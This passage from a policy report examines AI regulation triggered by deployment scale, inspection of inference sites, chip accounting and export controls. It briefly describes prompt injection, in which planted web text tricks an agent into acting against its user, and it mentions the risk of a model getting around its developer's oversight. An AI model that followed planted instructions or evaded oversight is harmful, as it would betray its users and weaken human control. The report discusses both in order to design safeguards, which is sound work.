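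For capabilities with no workable defense, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare restrictions on development and spread, including moratoria, before the capabilities appear. The access effect also limits how long such restrictions would work. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a worldwide ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would delay a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP by about two and a half years, and governments would have to agree on a stricter limit within that time.

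## Rules triggered by the scale of deployment

A training threshold covers less each year as training gets cheaper. But serving a model to 100 million people, or running hundreds of thousands of copies inside one company, still takes thousands of machines. Governments could therefore impose duties once a model's users, its developer's revenue or the compute spent on running it pass a set level. The training-only regime has no such trigger.

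### Why scale matters apart from capability

Suppose a model gives seriously harmful advice in one conversation out of 100,000. If 1,000 people each have ten conversations a day with it, this happens about once every ten days. With 100 million users, it happens 10,000 times a day, although the model is no more capable than before.

Wide use also makes a model more attractive to attackers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of prompt injection, in which someone plants text on a web page to trick an AI agent into acting against its user. If hundreds of millions of people, companies and public agencies rely on one system, one successful attack could make many of their systems fail at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to the failure of a large bank, and note that the damage could be severe even if the model could not cause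 a catastrophe by itself.

The number of copies matters too, because it determines how much work a model can do, including harmful work:

- copies running at once = available inference compute / compute per copy

A copy here means one conversation or one agent at work. Many copies can share the weights in one machine's memory.

Kumar and Manning assume in their forecast that 60% of AI compute in 2026 goes to things other than training released models, mostly inference and experiments. A developer with 100,000 Nvidia B300 chips that used that whole share to run Kimi K3 would be running it on 60,000 chips, or 7,500 machines of the kind Openzeka tested. In Openzeka's test, a machine served 64 users at about 27.5 tokens per second.

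- compute per copy: 2 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 27.5 ≈ 5.72 × 10^12 FLOP per second
- compute that the 60,000 chips deliver in this kind of work: about 2.74 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- copies running at once: 2.74 × 10^18 / 5.72 × 10^12 ≈ 480,000

Memory limits how much compute the chips deliver in practice, and the calculation has to use that amount as the available compute. Assuming 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, which is less than half its peak, would give more than ten million copies.

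A criminal group with one of these machines could make about one and a half attempts a day at a task that takes 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for its simulated network attack, while the developer's 7,500 machines could make over 11,000. Both figures would fall by about two thirds at the speed LMSYS measured for long coding sessions. The group and the developer would be using the same weights, so a rule based on training compute would treat them alike.

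If heavy inference makes each task take 100 times more compute, the developer can run only 4,800 copies at once. Ord considers the number of copies important because it affects how large a shock a new model causes on the day it is ready. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run "millions" of copies of it.

### Counting users

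Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can consider how many users a model has when deciding whether to classify it as a systemic risk, even if the model falls below the training threshold. One criterion in Annex XIII is a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once the provider has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the Act gives no figure. Passing 10,000 business users doesn't classify a model automatically, because the Commission still has to weigh the criteria and decide.

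The provider has the registration records, so it is the first to know how many registered users a model has, but it learns this only after release. The number is also easy to understate, because a cloud company that resells access may appear as one customer, and people who download open weights don't have to register with anyone.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that on 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot subject to these rules. OpenAI must now assess risks every year, including those to children, elections and users' mental health. It must also undergo independent audits and give data to regulators and approved researchers.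 Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties (Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*), at least 15 months after ChatGPT passed the limit. By October 2025, OpenAI had disclosed an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). The Commission then hoped to finish its procedure in the first quarter of 2026 (Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*). By the time it decided, OpenAI's figure had reached 159 million.

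Part of the delay came from a legal question that the Commission won't have to settle again. The law covers search engines and platforms, and it was unclear whether a chatbot that writes its own answers counts as a search engine. The Commission decided that ChatGPT does, partly because it searches the web. A programming agent that never searches might not count, however many people use it. The law also counts each service's users separately and relies on the companies' own figures, so a developer whose model reaches people through many other companies' apps could stay below the limit.

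The EU made user numbers more important in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sole responsibility for enforcing the AI Act against AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. The office can inspect company premises and order a system off the market. The regulation changes little for ChatGPT, because the AI Office is also generally responsible for systems built on a company's own model, whatever their size. It matters more for a large social network that builds another company's model into its service.

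South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires a foreign company to appoint a local representative if its AI services average a million daily users in the country or if its revenue passes certain limits. The act's special safety duties depend on training compute, not on number of users. China's 2023 rules require a security assessment before launch for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, with no minimum number of users. Chinese draft rules from December 2025 on chatbots that imitate human companions would require an assessment at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

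Of these, only China's approach to public services reliably takes effect before a flaw can reach many people. A user threshold takes effect after the product has become popular, which is too late for the first victims but still useful against a flaw that would otherwise affect people for years.

### Counting revenue

California, New York and Illinois all give extra duties to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The same wording appears in AGORA's copy of California's law, the New York State Senate's amending bill and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In all three states, the revenue test applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A company could serve 100 million people with a model trained on 9 × 10^25 FLOP and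 have no duties under these laws if it trained nothing larger.

The figure is as much a political compromise as a measure of risk. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers raised it from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to answer opponents' concerns. New York's original act used spending instead of revenue, defining a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute, with at least one frontier model that cost more than $5 million to train, according to the New York State Senate's text. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster describes. The change favors a startup that spends its investors' money on training but has few customers.

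Revenue is simple to measure, because companies and their accountants already measure it. A company can't easily hide it by splitting up, because the laws count the combined revenue of all businesses under common control. Moving abroad also does little to help a developer avoid the laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states.

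The drawback is timing. Suppose a developer earns $400 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028. Throughout 2028, while its product spreads to most of its customers, it doesn't count as large. It becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029, and under the Illinois bill it then has another 90 days before it must hire an independent auditor. (The audit requirement itself starts in 2028, as does the duty to publish a safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.)

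Revenue is also a poor measure of how widely people use a model. A supermarket chain that trains one frontier model for its own warehouses easily passes the revenue test, while a company that offers a free chatbot to 100 million users may not.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should apply to companies rather than to individual models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another amount, or count only spending on compute. A company would know from its own budget whether the law applied, possibly before it had trained anything.

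They give three main arguments for this approach. Companies change more slowly than models, so the definition would need less updating. A developer would report regularly on everything it was building, so nobody would have to decide whether a fine-tuned or recombined model counts as a new one. And some risks don't come from any single model. A company might have a powerful agent that knows nothing about dangerous pathogens and a much weaker model that does know about them. Neither may look alarming when tested separately, but the company could run them together.

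A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, labor and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few developers at the frontier, the split would be obvious. This is convincing for one company that divides itself on paper, but it doesn't address companies that are independent of each other.

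The sample threshold is also high compared with the cost of training. A company could spend less than $1 billion a year and still pay for salaries, experiments and several training runs of 10^26 FLOP, which Heim and Koessler price at about $70 million each. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these companies but remove part of the proposal's appeal, which is that it spares smaller firms and lets regulators concentrate their limited expertise on a few large ones.

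Ball and Ramakrishnan see a more serious objection. If models well behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons, rules for the largest developers will miss many dangerous models. They say they "do not have any very good answer" to this. They think strict limits on possessing such models might then be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without close international cooperation. They would still regulate the leading developers, whose newest systems may pose risks nobody has seen before.

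The US government is also considering regulating developers through a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that makes binding rules under a government agency's supervision. *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, recommends that it cover all frontier developers, with a right of appeal to the agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body or that its rules would be stifling.

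California's SB 53 offers reasonable criteria for comparing these options. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell early that they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Planned spending is the best test for early notice, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because a private company's budget is confidential. User numbers give poor early notice because no developer knows before launch how popular its product will be.

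### Counting inference compute

None of these laws counts inference compute, although of the four measures it most closely tracks the amount of work a model does. A government could require developers to register once they devote, say, 1,000 accelerators to one model. That many B300s could run about 8,000 copies of K3 at once.

The developer knows this number as soon as it assigns the chips, before any customer uses the model. A cloud company may not know which model a customer runs, so checking a developer's declaration requires technical means or inspections. The trigger could apply before a model is widely used, but someone could misuse a single copy before the trigger applies.

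A fixed limit in FLOP per second becomes less restrictive as developers make models more efficient. Under the copies formula, a model with a third as many active parameters needs a third of the compute for each token, so three times as many copies can run within the same limit. The regulator could set a maximum number of copies instead, but would then need to know each model's size and how fast its copies run.

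A limit that covers only the largest deployments today would soon cover many ordinary ones, because AI compute is growing quickly. Kumar and Manning expect the total to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assume that the share for uses other than training released models will rise from 60% in 2026 to 70% in 2028. Those uses would then have about 20 times as much compute in 2028 as in 2026.

Developers could also avoid the limit by splitting their inference among versions of a model. A developer that fine-tunes a model slightly for each large customer might claim to run fifty models, each below the limit. The law would have to count the total inference of all versions derived from the same weights, across all the clouds and affiliates that run them. That is feasible when one company controls the versions, but much harder when unrelated companies made them.

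Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare a model's largest reasoning budget and prove the declaration with signed technical specifications and logs. For open-weight models, the proposal asks only for disclosure in the model card. The declared budget would not work as a trigger based on the scale of deployment, because a service with a small budget per request can still have 100 million users.

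### Copies inside the company

A developer can run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model without having any customers. The copies might do AI research, write software or, in an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, trade on the financial markets. User counts don't measure any of this activity. China's 2023 rules expressly leave out companies that don't offer their models to the public. California's law defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party", so a model that stays inside the company doesn't trigger the public report due at release.

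The EU's rules have a similar gap. Ord points out that models above the EU's training threshold require oversight only when a developer puts them on the European market. A company could therefore make its best model much more capable without outsiders knowing. Governments would have less time to prepare, and the eventual release would be a greater shock. He thinks this strengthens the case for regulating developers.

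California and Illinois have partly closed the gap for large developers. These developers' safety frameworks must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The summaries are exempt from public-records laws, which protects trade secrets but keeps outside researchers from checking the assessments. The laws don't require developers to say how many copies of a model they run.

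A startup without customers would escape even this. Suppose it trains a frontier model with investors' money, then rents 60,000 B300s to run 480,000 copies internally. It would not count as a large developer in any of the three states, because it has no revenue. Renting the chips alone would cost about $2.3 billion a year at $4.29 per chip-hour, Featherless's price for the less powerful H200.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text counts spending on activities meant "to develop or train" advanced models, so whether it covers the startup depends on what the copies do. If they do AI research, the startup's counted spending is far above $1 billion, but if they trade shares, most of the spending may not count. Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, a trigger based on compute spending, would cover both cases if lawmakers worded it to include inference. A rule that counts the chips running one model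 would also cover both, as long as it makes no exception for internal use.

### Four deployments compared

| Trigger | Hosted model with 100 million users | Stolen weights run by a small group | Published weights on a thousand unrelated hosts | Many copies inside one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Yes, after a delay; under EU platform law, only with 45 million users in the EU | No | Only hosts that are large themselves | No |
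| Revenue | Usually, from the following year | No | Perhaps the original developer, but few hosts | Only if the company earns enough from other business |
| Developer's spending | Usually, and often before release | No | Perhaps the original developer, but few hosts | Yes, if the spending counts |
| Inference compute | Yes | No, unless the limit is as low as one machine | Only if the law adds the hosts together | Yes, if the law includes internal use |

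All four triggers can reach the hosted model, where a rule is most effective because the developer holds the weights. If a regulator finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can correct it for all 100 million users at once or switch the model off. The choice of trigger mainly affects how soon the duties begin. A government could combine triggers, using planned spending to identify developers early and user numbers to add stricter duties for popular services.

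When a model's weights are published, its total use can be just as large while each host stays small. If a thousand hosts have 100,000 users each, they serve 100 million people together, but each has less than a four-hundredth of the EU's platform threshold. If 1% of a host's users are active at once, it needs about 16 machines with eight accelerators each. A law that counts the hosts together must also specify who is responsible for the total. The original developer can't correct or recall the copies, and a small host has no control over the other 999. Giving every host a few basic duties, whatever its size, would work better than waiting for one to become large.

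The small group with stolen weights has no customers, no revenue and perhaps one machine. A compute threshold low enough to cover that machine would also cover every hospital or software firm that owns a similar one, and the thieves would be the least likely to register theirs. Rules for large developers can still make theft less likely by requiring better security. But under the California and Illinois texts, unauthorized access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone has been hurt may therefore have no duty to report it under that provision, even though a warning would be most useful then.

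## Overseeing large inference sites and the supply of chips

A rule that applies once a developer runs a model on 1,000 accelerators works only if someone outside the company can count the accelerators and find out what they are used for. Cloud companies, inspectors and chip exporters could each do part of this. All of them would need some control over inference hardware, so the training-only regime would have to limit the spread of that hardware.

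### Customer checks by cloud companies

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should have to know who their customers are, as banks do. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the proposal, a provider would check a customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. It would also add up the customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at any data or code.

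A warning at a quarter of the compute threshold works well for training. An H100 running at half its peak 16-bit speed needs 5.6 million hours to reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the warning would come after 1.4 million chip-hours, long before the run ended. But a customer who runs a compressed Kimi K3 on eight H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed, uses only 70,000 chip-hours a year, far too few to trigger the warning, whatever the model is doing.

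Someone has to look at the requests to find dangerous inference. Ansari points out that training checks deal with large customers and long jobs, while inference consists of many small requests, often generated by programs. The million-user service described earlier would produce about 2.4 billion 1,000-token answers a day. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, staff would have to review about 240,000 false alarms a day. A careful user could also split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions and spread them over several accounts.

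Companies that host models see users' requests, unlike providers that only rent out machines, and some already store those requests temporarily. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though approved customers can opt out.

Identity checks are still worth having, because a group that rents sixteen accelerators to run stolen weights would have to give a name that police could investigate later. But the group could rent from a provider in another country, or buy the machines itself, leaving police no provider to ask.

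### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting means showing what all of a site's chips did, so that no hidden training run can fit in the remainder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, outline the method. For a site with 1,000 H100s, it might go like this:

1. Inspectors count the chips. Over 30 days, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours.
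2. The operator hands over a register of 560,000 chip-hours for serving models, 90,000 for fine-tuning and 50,000 for repairs and idle time.
3. The inspectors check the register, for example by running some of the jobs again.
4. They subtract the 700,000 confirmed chip-hours from the total. The remaining 20,000 are enough for 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP at half the chips' peak speed.

The MIRI draft agreement limits runs to 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size takes about 560,000 chip-hours, so it can't have happened at this site during the month. But the draft also requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. The remaining chip-hours are enough for three runs of that size, so enforcing lower limits requires a much more complete register.

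The third step is especially hard for inference, because the same answers can take very different amounts of machine time. In Openzeka's test, a machine produced about 17 times as much text when it served 64 users at once instead of one. An operator could serve its customers 64 at a time, record them as served one by one, and use the other 94% of the declared time for training. Counting FLOP instead of hours wouldn't solve this, since a machine serving 64 users does arithmetic at only about 2% of its peak speed. Inspectors need to estimate how fast an efficient operator could have done the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of estimate among the problems that still need research.

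Inspectors can check the register by rerunning surprisingly few jobs. If 1% of its entries are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. As with traffic checks against theft, the inspectors have to allow for small rounding differences between chips. They also need a shared facility for the reruns. Its machines would hold the operator's weights and its customers' prompts, so the operator must trust them not to leak, and a rival state must trust their results. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". An operator might also write code that passes a partial rerun while doing something else the rest of the time, and Baker and colleagues want tests to detect that.

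Accounting covers only the sites that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues therefore combine technical checks with whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. They think the methods that rely on people could give a state some assurance fairly quickly. It will probably be possible to evade the technical methods until there is "substantial progress" on the open problems.

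### Classifying work from the outside

Inspectors could avoid looking at code if power use, network traffic and memory activity showed what a cluster was doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise the work, and accuracy falls when a training run is split among providers.

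Power use alone is a poor guide to whether a site is training models or running inference. Training BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, took about 3,600 kWh a day, or 150 kW on average. A dozen eight-accelerator machines serving K3 draw about as much. Even correctly classifying a workload as inference doesn't rule out training, because most of the compute in a reinforcement learning run may go to ordinary inference.

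Scher and Thiergart think restricting what a group of chips can do is more promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything outside, which is fast enough for text but too slow for the corrections that training clusters exchange. They expect this to require only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code, though inspectors would have to visit.

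The numbers partly support them. Sixteen machines like Openzeka's, with 128 B300s in total, send out about 0.9 megabits of text per second. At that rate, sending one of the compressed 2 GB messages from the Covenant-72B run would take almost five hours. That would seriously hamper training, although some methods let groups of machines work for hundreds of steps between exchanges.

However, the cap does not limit a training run that fits inside a single group. If each B300 sustains 10^15 FLOP per second, a group of 128 would reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days without any outside connection, and 10^25 in about two and a half years. Bandwidth caps could therefore help enforce the EU's threshold, but not a limit as low as MIRI's unless the groups were much smaller.

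### Guarantees built into the hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This processor could confirm that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of compute without revealing the exact figure. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys that make such confirmations believable. The chip could also be designed to stop working unless its owner installs an update every few months.

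For inference, the processor's most useful feature is that it could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips can run them. A thief who copied the file couldn't run it without an approved chip. This would restore the second barrier that the training-only regime removes, but only for models that never leave such hardware in readable form. It wouldn't protect weights that are already public or restrict the millions of existing chips without enclosures.

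Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart think one design could be ready to test and fit to existing chips in under two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a longer timeline for on-chip metering, citing an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have it. If work started now, enough chips would have it sometime between 2032 and 2034.

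### How ready the methods are

The first three ratings in this table and the development times for on-chip metering come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The other ratings summarize what Scher and Thiergart or Baker and colleagues say about their own proposals.

| Method | Readiness | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Usable now | An honest provider; privately owned machines are outside the records |
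| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Providers share information |
| Workload classification | Usable now with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion | Tests against disguised work |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Probably feasible with minor changes | Physical access for inspectors |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Needs research | A data center that both sides trust |
| On-chip metering | Needs research; 5.5 to 8 years until widespread | Chips that resist tampering |
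| Whistleblower programs | Usable now | Staff who are willing to report |

Ansari, who also wrote the hardware survey, published a survey in September 2026 of controls applied when AI is used. It rates twenty methods, such as identifying customers, filtering answers and switching off a service. Fifteen have commercial components in use today, although there is little law on inference. But a method gets the top rating if the product exists, even if nobody has shown that it would satisfy a regulator.

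Ansari then rates each method by who might try to get around it. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs the model itself, three are partly effective and seventeen fail, as one would expect, since most of the methods rely on the operator to keep honest logs and apply the filters. Even the partial ratings may be generous, because one of them is for rate limits, which a state with its own servers can set as high as it likes.

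The exact counts are not very reliable. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person rechecked the readiness of seven methods, agreeing on five and rating two slightly more strictly. The evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon. The ratings don't cover models on people's own hardware, where Ansari sees no option except controlling the hardware.

### Export rules and memory bandwidth

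The United States controls who may buy advanced AI chips, mainly according to how fast the chips do arithmetic. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 15,800.

Limiting chips by total processing performance (TPP) works better for training than for inference, where memory bandwidth usually limits the speed for one user. Nvidia took advantage of this difference with the H20, a chip it designed for China after the US tightened its export rules in October 2023. The limit for a chip of that size was a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 had 2,368.

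| | H100 | H20 | H20 compared with H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 989 | 148 | 15% |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth, TB per second | 3.35 | 4.0 | 119% |

A Chinese company would need almost seven of Nvidia's H20 chips to match the computing power of one H100 in training. The H20's calculated maximum speed for serving a single user, however, is about a fifth higher than the H100's. In April 2025 the US government required a license to export the H20 to China, partly because of the chip's memory bandwidth, but that summer it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip there again.

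US export rules now include a limit on memory bandwidth, but it is high. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, officials review exports to China case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB per second. Chips at or above either limit face a presumption of denial. The H200 is below both limits, and sixteen of them can run K3 at full precision. Sales to China may not exceed half of a product's American sales, a US laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must control who uses the chips remotely for training or inference. These conditions give the government some oversight of inference hardware, but after delivery they depend on the buyer's cooperation.

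Chinese companies outside China also need licenses, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. They could still rent chips in somebody else's data center, and BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to close that option. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster says that linked sites count together toward this limit. Existing operators above the limit have 90 days to get a license, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) notes an exemption for systems that recommend products or posts.

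Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or H200s, enough to run 47 full-precision copies of K3. A company might also stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected operators. So the rule makes secret training abroad harder and mass deployment less convenient, but it still leaves plenty of hardware for a few important tasks.

It also doesn't stop other companies from running Chinese models. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) count at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. China can't make enough advanced chips to serve foreign customers itself, so American hardware helps its models spread. The analysts see this mainly as a commercial problem for the United States. It is also an opportunity for safety, because these hosts depend on American chips and the U.S.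 government could make basic customer checks a condition of supply.

### The smallest site worth inspecting

Inspectors can't visit every machine that can run a frontier-scale model. The number of possible sites rises quickly as the limit falls. The site numbers in the table are upper bounds because they are calculated as if all 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count were in sites of exactly the given size, when most are in larger ones. The times are calculated at half the H100's peak 16-bit speed.

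| Chips per site | Where the figure comes from | Sites, at most | Time for one site of H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | What satellites reliably detect | 2,000 | 2 days |
| 1,000 | Illustration | 20,000 | 23 days |
| 760 | US rule of November 2026 | 27,000 | 31 days |
| 16 | MIRI draft agreement | 1.3 million | 4 years |

The International Atomic Energy Agency has roughly 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations under its safeguards, so inspecting 2,000 data centers would be a task of similar size. If there were 20,000 data centers, a government could require records from all of them and visit a sample. Inspecting 1.3 million sites would be something like searching private offices.

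A practical lower limit is therefore around 1,000 accelerators, or about a megawatt, though this estimate could easily be off by a factor of three. The January 2025 chip rule, since rescinded, set a threshold in the same range. It let most foreign buyers receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a full license, according to the law-firm summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Baker and colleagues also limit their methods to thousands of chips running for months.

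At that limit, inspectors would see any company that serves a frontier model to the public from a large site. They would miss the criminal group, whose eight accelerators are 1/125 of the limit, and a state that spreads a large training run over fifty buildings with 80 chips in each.

Scher and Thiergart suspect that an agreement between rival states would have to cover fairly small sites for this reason. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Inspectors could count the chips on arrival and use cameras to check that they stay. Or a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations. An answer received within 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,500 km away, because nothing travels faster than light. But if a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key, another device can answer in its place. Secure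 chips of this kind would make it practical to oversee much smaller sites, since inspectors wouldn't have to visit.

### Privacy, competition and poorer countries

Reading requests is far more intrusive than counting chip-hours. People ask models about illnesses, legal trouble and unpublished work, and a store of their questions would attract thieves and governments. Reruns increase this risk because inspectors need the original prompts. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A government could reasonably limit itself to identity checks and chip counts for rented machines, and leave reading requests to the companies that host models, since they already filter those requests.

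The costs would also fall unevenly on companies. Amazon and Google already have systems for checking customers and keeping logs, while a small host would have to build them. Both companies also develop their own models, so strict reporting rules could show them what competing developers are doing on their clouds. A threshold of 1,000 accelerators would exempt most small hosts, which is another reason not to set it much lower.

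The November rule can put companies in poorer countries at a disadvantage. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A Brazilian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a license to buy hardware that an American competitor can install in the same city without one. Brazilian hospitals can still rent computing from the American company, but they then depend on it and on the US government for a service they could otherwise have run themselves.

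Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could check how buyers use exported chips, it would have less need to restrict whole countries. These checks are still mostly unfinished, but the restrictions are already in force.
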